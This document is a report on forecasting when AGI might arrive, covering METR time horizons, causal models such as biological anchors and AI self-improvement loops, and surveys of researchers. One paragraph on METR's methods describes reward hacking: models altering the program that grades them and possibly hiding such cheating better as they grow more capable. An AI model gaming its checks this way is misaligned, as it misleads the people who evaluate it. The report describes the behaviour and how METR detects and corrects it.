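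Later models show more clearly than Opus 4.6 that progress did not stop at twice the level of 2025. METR issued its 16-hour warning on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, and it would have had little reason to do so if that model's result had been far below 16 hours. Sixteen hours is more than four times GPT-5's horizon. Progress may still stop at a higher level, so a government that plans for a plateau should keep that scenario but raise the level at which it expects the plateau.

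### Screens, robots and cars

METR's main series covers software and research. For other kinds of work, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used the published scores of existing tests and estimated how long their questions take people. Hobbs and colleagues took these figures from it:

| Kind of task | Longest task at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months |
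| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months |
| Driving (Tesla) | 93 minutes | 20 months |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months |
| Computer use by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months |

The figures date from mid-2025, and METR regards each one as noisy. For some tests it had only an overall score for each model, so it had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. It still found growth in every area it examined, though at very different levels. Systems that operated a computer through screenshots lagged those that wrote code by a factor of 40 to 100, often because they clicked in the wrong place. That gap has evidently narrowed since, given Claude Fable 5.2's high score on a later version of the computer-use test.

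Driving improved much more slowly. METR had no set of driving tasks to time, so it used data collected by Tesla owners and tracking apps on how far the cars go before the self-driving system disengages. It converted the distances into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. A system that fails at random every *k* minutes on average has an even chance of driving for about 0.69*k* minutes without failing, so a 93-minute horizon corresponds to one disengagement about every 134 minutes.

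At a steady 20 months per doubling, the horizon for driving would take more than 11 years to reach 167 hours. The horizon for computer use, which started at less than two minutes, would reach it in a little over four years. But the driving trend covers only Tesla's cars. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but could not find the data to include it. Tesla owners may also switch the driving system on only where they trust it, which would make the system look better than it is.

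Forecasters can use time horizons only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and for some abilities this isn't the case. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give it a 50% success rate on videos more than 1,000 minutes long, which mainly shows that long videos are not much harder for it than short ones. On a test of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, and METR could not explain why.

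METR chose these tests because they already existed, and researchers tend to build tests for abilities they expect AI to acquire soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the tests covers. Under a definition like the OECD's, AGI arrives only when AI acquires the last required ability, so the date could depend on abilities whose trends these tests don't measure.

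### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics have long complained that METR's tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists unrealistic tasks first among its objections and blames the graph's popularity on a "sheen of rigor". METR accepts part of the criticism. Most real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program does the scoring. Its January note adds that developers can train models on anything a program can grade. Tests scored by programs therefore tend to overstate what the models can do.

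The usual reply is that the growth rate matters more than the level. If real tasks are so much harder that horizons on them are ten times shorter than the measured ones, the trend needs 3.3 extra doublings to reach each milestone. That delays every milestone by about ten months at the fastest of METR's three rates and 21 months at the slowest, a correction small enough for a government to accept.

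The reply fails if horizons on real work also grow more slowly, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do. According to Naam, the length of the real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, at 80% success, rose much more slowly between June and October than extending METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks that staff give to AI may change as the models improve. But this is the right kind of evidence to collect, because a growing gap between horizons on tests and on real work would undermine any forecast based on the tests.

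### Success half the time

A tool that fails half the time is of little use for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. In its January note, METR mentions tasks that are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR chose 50% because it can estimate that point best. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates. It has no direct evidence about the 99% horizon. To measure that, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, almost all of them free of errors.

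Even the 80% figures are in dispute. METR fits each system's curve with only two parameters, so failing a few trivial, very short tasks flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

According to the reanalysis, by contrast, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and a system that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty will do worse on one picked at random, because the hard tasks lower its success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR agreed that horizons should be measured on randomly picked tasks, but had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as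 METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the reanalysis projects that AI will reach one-month tasks at 80% success in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and 20 months later, in October 2030, for randomly picked ones.

### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

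The latest and most important part of the trend depends on the fewest measurements. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. It estimated the rest, and by its own analysis 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too long than too short. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between seven and nine, although METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

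These errors matter less for the long-run trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours and an error of a factor of two at one end changes the average doubling time very little. They matter a great deal for whether growth has recently accelerated, which depends on the newest models and the longest tasks. METR acknowledges in its note that if it has misjudged the lengths of long tasks in one direction, it may also have misjudged the acceleration of 2025.

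Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was at the low end of the two-to-30-minute range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it by early 2025. Some of the rapid growth in measured horizons in those years may reflect the choice of tasks more than the pace of AI progress.

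Models can also get a passing score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A model might alter the program that checks its answer. METR uses keywords and language models to search the records of its runs for such cases, has several people review the suspicious ones, and rescores them where necessary. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on. These checks only correct for the cheating that METR detects. A more capable model may hide its cheating better, which would raise the measured horizon without a matching gain in ability.

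### From longer tasks to general ability

Even with a perfect measurement of the time horizon, a forecaster would have to decide how long a task a system must complete before it counts as general, and nobody has established such a length. METR's researchers focused mainly on one month. The reanalysis used 125 years, a threshold from a model of when AI could replace programmers. The OECD's dates imply between 52 and 227 years, depending on whether task time is counted around the clock or only in working hours. At a steady doubling every seven months, moving the threshold from one working month to 125 working years delays the date by more than six years.

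There is also no agreed definition of a very long task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Most work that takes people months also involves colleagues, managers and changing instructions, and METR's January set has no tasks in which the AI system deals with a person over several exchanges. According to METR's note, nobody could say whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

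A longer time horizon on software tasks does not necessarily bring the other abilities in the definitions of AGI. Keeping track of a bug for a day is some evidence of memory, but a system can get better at that without learning to judge the mood of a group or dress a patient.

METR's November update includes a small test of the link between coding and judgement. The new tasks asked models to grade philosophical arguments and to design evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did. Developers have made models better at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but they have no equally easy way to reward a good choice of research question. If later models improve on these tasks as fast as they do on code,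 the time horizon will become much better evidence about general ability.

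## Models that derive a date from causes

Extending a trend means assuming that whatever produced it will continue. A causal model breaks the trend into its causes, such as chips, money and research, and derives a date from assumptions about each of them. If investment in chips looks likely to slow, a forecaster can lower that one input and recalculate.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this type is from *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated as a draft in 2020. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), software whose effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution.

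Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she based her estimates, which she called "anchors", on biology. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person needs about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. This was the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, was her estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution. Three other anchors assumed a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain and differed in how long it must work before it learns whether it has done well. The sixth drew on the size of the human genome. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and reserved another 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

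Cotra then assumed that the computation required would halve every two to three years, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Last, she estimated how much computation a developer could buy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to about 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the total weight she gave to requirements that a developer could meet by then.

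At these rates, cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply a developer's effective computing power by about 2.5 each year, so a requirement ten times larger delays the date by roughly two and a half years. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so switching between them changes the date by more than 40 years, even if spending never hits its limit.

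Cotra's median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, partly because she had lowered the threshold. She now thought a system that could automate AI research would be enough, because it could help to develop everything else.

The main criticism is of the anchors themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that the computation a brain uses tells us little about what a machine will need, because engineers will build the machine differently. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors serve to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. This is a fair defence of the wide range, but it supports the median much less, because the median depends on how Cotra weighted the anchors.

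Researchers can check Cotra's other inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast training methods improve. Most imply that the computation needed for a given ability falls by at least two-thirds each year, while Cotra's assumption implies a fall of only 20% to 30%. Anyone can put the faster rate into her model. No comparable measurement exists for the anchors, because nobody has yet trained the system they describe.

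### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The group published a timelines model with the scenario and replaced that model in December 2025.

The newer model derives dates for a series of milestones without using biological anchors. Its inputs include the growth of computing power and research staff, METR's time horizons, the time horizon AI would need to take over programming, and the rate at which AI improves at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. An "automated coder" exists when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" can also do the rest of AI research. A later milestone, AI that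 at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is the closest to AGI. At each step, AI speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

In December the group put the automated coder several years later than in its original model, mainly because it now expected less of a speedup from AI that automates only part of the work. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland earlier by a similar amount. They had added METR's new tasks and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. METR's measurements still have the weaknesses of any time horizon when they are used in a causal model.

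The mid-2028 date is for a machine that programs. Forecasting the step from there to AGI requires assumptions about research taste, for which there is far less data.

### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 a writer who uses the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which dealt with the original version. The most serious objection was to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. As with the OECD's accelerating dates, the result then depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and very little on AI's starting capability. titotal concluded that the choice of curve had largely determined the answer before any data went in. The critique also found that the curve fitted METR's historical record poorly and that parts of the code did not match the group's written description.

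Lifland accepted some of these points, corrected errors and thanked titotal for the work. He still defended the accelerating curve on conceptual grounds, arguing that going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon.

Neither argument establishes when the trend will speed up or by how much, and those numbers produced the early dates. The critique also shows the value of publishing models in full. If the group had announced only a median, titotal could have called it too early without being able to find the assumption responsible.

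### When AI improves AI

Part of the case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop. Better AI helps researchers find better training methods, and these produce better AI. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much of each improvement comes back as further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues express this with elasticities. An elasticity of 0.6 means that a 1% rise in one thing causes a 0.6% rise in another. They hold staff and computing power fixed and add two effects:

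*E* = *s* + *a* × *b*

Here *s* is the direct effect of existing methods on the rate of new discoveries, *a* is the effect of better methods on AI's capabilities, and *b* is the effect of those capabilities on the rate of discovery. The value of *s* is low when researchers have already found the easy ideas. If *E* is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless developers keep adding both.

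To see why the dividing line is 1, suppose that AI methods become twice as efficient. To double again in the same time, researchers must now make discoveries twice as fast, because they are doubling a larger amount. With *s* at 0.2, *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.6, *E* is 0.8 and discoveries come only 1.74 times as fast. With *b* at 1 instead, *E* is 1.2 and they come 2.3 times as fast. In this invented example, the first doubling takes a year in every case:

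| Time taken | Fading loop (*E* = 0.8) | Steady growth (*E* = 1) | Growing loop (*E* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

After two doublings, the fading and growing loops are only about three months apart, and an outsider with noisy test scores could hardly tell them apart. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which presents a similar threshold, also concludes that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without crossing it. Crossing the threshold may also change little for a long time. At *E* = 1.02, the ten doublings take 9.4 years, only slightly less than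 with steady growth. A related economic model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also allows for decades of slow change just above the threshold.

The growing loop in the table would reach infinity in less than eight years if the doublings could keep getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. A large training run can take three months or more. The eleventh doubling in the example would take exactly three months, so if each doubling needed such a run, the acceleration would end there, with AI still improving sixteenfold a year.

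### How the loop weakens

The values of *s*, *a* and *b* can change as AI advances. In most industries that economists have studied, ideas get harder to find, and it takes more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a loop can slow down. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps, each using 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computation for that step tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold cut brings it to 50.5. Further improvements to that step soon make almost no difference, so growth speeds up only temporarily.

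Limited computing power weakens the link between capability and discovery, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas, most of them would have to wait to be tested. Some improvements in method also bring their full benefit only in very large models, so a better algorithm may have to wait for more chips.

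More capable AI can ease this constraint by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this loop and find that it can help offset diminishing returns to ideas. But factories and power stations take years to build, so the loop works much more slowly than a change to software.

### Two estimates from September 2026

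Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From past data, they estimated how much research effort improves methods and how strongly better methods raise the score. The remaining unknown is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity. Given their other two estimates, the loop sustains itself if that increase is at least 15%.

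They then roughly estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

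This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold depends on how fast training methods improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates. The thresholds below follow from putting each one into their formula and leaving everything else unchanged:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
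| 2.5 times | Initial training, at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 7% |

With the last estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion changes. The 9% is also an average, so the recent rate may be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have added 19%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort yields less and the threshold is higher. Two of the authors wrote in a July note for METR that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

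The second paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), appeared two weeks later. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite Cunningham and colleagues and agree that AI has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They focus mostly on what would happen once AI had automated all AI research.

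They calculate that one leading developer could at that point run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. The outcome would depend on the returns to research effort, *r*, which, like *E*, must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, AI progress would rise to ten times today's rate over about a year and a half.

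Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on whether something else limits progress. If experiments need to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. If small experiments remain a good guide to large models, they might. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. The paper also lacks direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps such as training runs would slow progress. It is best read as a case for taking the possibility of an explosion seriously, with a specific account of what could prevent one.

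The paper gives no probability that an explosion will happen. For a related event, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. That is a personal judgement from public information, not the output of either model. Even if this happens, the successors might improve by less each time, so full automation does not guarantee that *r* stays above 1.

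### AI as normal technology

Not everyone agrees that forecasts should focus on the laboratory. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its report on a July 2025 workshop that some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out a broader alternative.

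Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, through people and institutions that kept control of them. They expect the same of AI. They distinguish three stages: advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Something different limits how fast each stage can move. Electric motors brought large gains to factories only after some 40 years, because owners had to redesign buildings and production around them.

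Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely used sepsis prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly, even if the next tool does well in tests. Much of the knowledge AI lacks also exists only inside organisations, or comes only from trying things on real patients and customers. On this view, AGI is a poor milestone because a definition based on capability doesn't show when the economy or daily life will change.

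Their essay makes a causal claim that evidence can test, that the slowest stage sets the pace, though it gives no equations or median date. Evidence from outside the AI companies mostly supports the claim. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The claim fits less well inside the AI companies. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. An AI developer has no patients to protect when it tests a training method, and the people who build the tool also use it.

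Both sides could therefore be right. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy lag behind. A labour ministry might then see little change for years, but a defence ministry would have less time, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise before using a system that finds software flaws. The two sides still disagree about whether abilities learned on tasks with quick, checkable answers will carry over to messier work.

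### The numbers nobody has measured

A causal model can show which quantities lie behind a disagreement about a date. Someone who expects rapid acceleration and someone who doesn't can put their own numbers into the same equation and find which quantity they disagree about, as the table of thresholds does for the speed of improvement in training methods. But when nobody has measured a quantity, the modeller has to guess it, and the resulting date may look more precise than the guess.

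A few companies hold most of the missing numbers for the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much these companies spend on running AI to do research. They ask the companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory, because a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing.

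Some of the evidence would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers say that extra staff would achieve little without extra computing power, a sudden supply of AI researchers would probably achieve less than one would expect from their number. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who choose between staff and computing power every time they plan a budget.

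## Surveys and forecasting panels

Another way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to ask people who might know. AI researchers have answered surveys on the subject for more than a decade, and panels and websites now collect forecasts all year round. The median dates for something like human-level AI range from the early 2030s to the end of the century. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the question is worded, who is asked and how the answers are combined.

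### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two conferences, and those since 2023 have drawn on five conferences and a journal.

Respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some also estimate when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines.

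| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the next two rounds. AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, and the dates in the last row are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the organisers' own 2023 survey had almost 1,200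 more respondents.

In 2016, the researchers surveyed thought machines that could do every task were 45 years away. By the end of 2024, they thought such machines were 18 years away. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the median forecast date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between those two surveys. AI Impacts also recruited from four more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference to the answers.

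Answers about particular tasks changed much less. Both rounds covered the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates moved only one year closer on average. For 11 of the tasks, they moved further away. Researchers already expected AI to do most of these tasks within about a decade, so those dates had less room to move closer. Even so, the 13-year shift looks more like a change in general outlook than the sum of many small revisions.

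The latest answers are also nearly two years old. The researchers whose median answer was 2042 had not yet seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the later GPT-6 Astra.

### Every task or every occupation

Because an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, can presumably do the surgeon's job. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents to the 2023 survey forecast that it would come 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents is unlikely to explain the gap.

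Grace and colleagues say they do not know why answers to the two questions differed, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

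Whatever the cause, many respondents evidently had no settled date in mind. A labour ministry could accurately cite the same survey for either 2047 or 2116. The early end of the forecast also depends on the wording, since respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that they could do every occupation by 2037.

Officials who compare surveys can also be misled by initials, because organisers use the same ones for different things. AI Impacts uses HLMI to mean high-level machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which presents a survey from 2019, uses it to mean *human*-level machine intelligence. This second standard is much easier to meet than one covering every task, because machines need only outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

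### Asking for a date or for a probability

Half of the respondents in 2023 estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Although both groups used the same definition, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

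The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced later dates when respondents were asked for probabilities rather than years. Nobody knows which form of question gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The published median of 2047 therefore lies between two quite different answers, and it would have been about a decade later if the organisers had asked only for probabilities.

### How many answers become one curve

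Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to each person's points. They then averaged the curves' heights in each year and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the combined forecast.

The year when respondents' average probability of AGI reaches 50% can differ from the year the middle respondent would give. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80%, 30% and 10%, and the chance by 2045 at 95%, 50% and 20%. The middle researcher reaches 50% in 2045. But the average rises from 40% in 2035 to 55% in 2045, so it passes 50% around 2042, earlier because the first researcher's high estimates raise it.

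Averaging affects the early tail even more. A joint forecast of 10% by 2027 could mean that everyone said 10%, or that one researcher in eight said 80% and the others said zero. A defence ministry would want to know which was the case, since in the second it could ask the confident minority for their reasons. The individual curves from 2023 vary widely.

The choice of curve also affects the result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement calls. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines never reach the milestone. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 median as 2059, but minor changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

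### Who was asked and who answered

An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents were participants at an AGI conference, while only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. AI Impacts avoids this tilt towards AGI specialists by inviting everyone it can find from a fixed list of publications.

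Most people invited to these surveys don't reply. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and then excluded people it had invited by mistake. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

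In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", that the project pays respondents to encourage everyone to take part, and that 95% of those who answer one question reach the end. Another survey of AI researchers, with more than 4,000 respondents, had a response rate of only 4%. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

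These are good answers to the charge that alarmed researchers inflated the results on extinction. They are less reassuring about dates, because how worried a person is about AGI does not determine how soon they expect it. AI Impacts' evidence on dates suggests that nonresponse made the median later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest.

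Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. A sample with more company staff might therefore give an earlier median date, but it would also contain more people whose pay depends on AI's success.

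### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. It asked how likely scaling up current approaches was to yield AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

The question did not cover how soon someone might find a better approach, so this figure does not show that AGI is far off, although sceptics often quote it as if it did. "Current approaches" is also vague. If a developer keeps the same type of model but adds a new way of training it, respondents could reasonably disagree about whether the approach is still current.

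In a small survey in October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers what AGI would require and when it would arrive. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% considered current methods sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

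Of the 103 researchers, 54 thought AGI would require a breakthrough, and 68 thought it was already here or would arrive within five years. At least 19 must therefore have held both views, so they did not see the need for a breakthrough as a reason to expect a long wait.

The sample is too small and too poorly documented to give a reliable date. The answer that AGI already exists is also partly due to the definition of AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6% for superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

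### What "80%, and 2050" means

The Forecasting Research Institute has gone further than most in asking for complete forecasts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answers a new survey every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then said when this would happen if it happened at all. The demanding definition of AGI required, among other things, that running the system cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave a probability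 of 80%. The conditional median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

A heading in the same post says that experts' median forecast is for AGI "by 2050", without repeating the condition. A reader might conclude that experts give AGI an even chance by then. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply:

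*F*(*t*) = 0.8 × *G*(*t*)

*F*(*t*) is the probability that the panel recognises AGI by year *t*, and *G*(*t*) is that probability given that the panel recognises AGI before 2100.

| By | If the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

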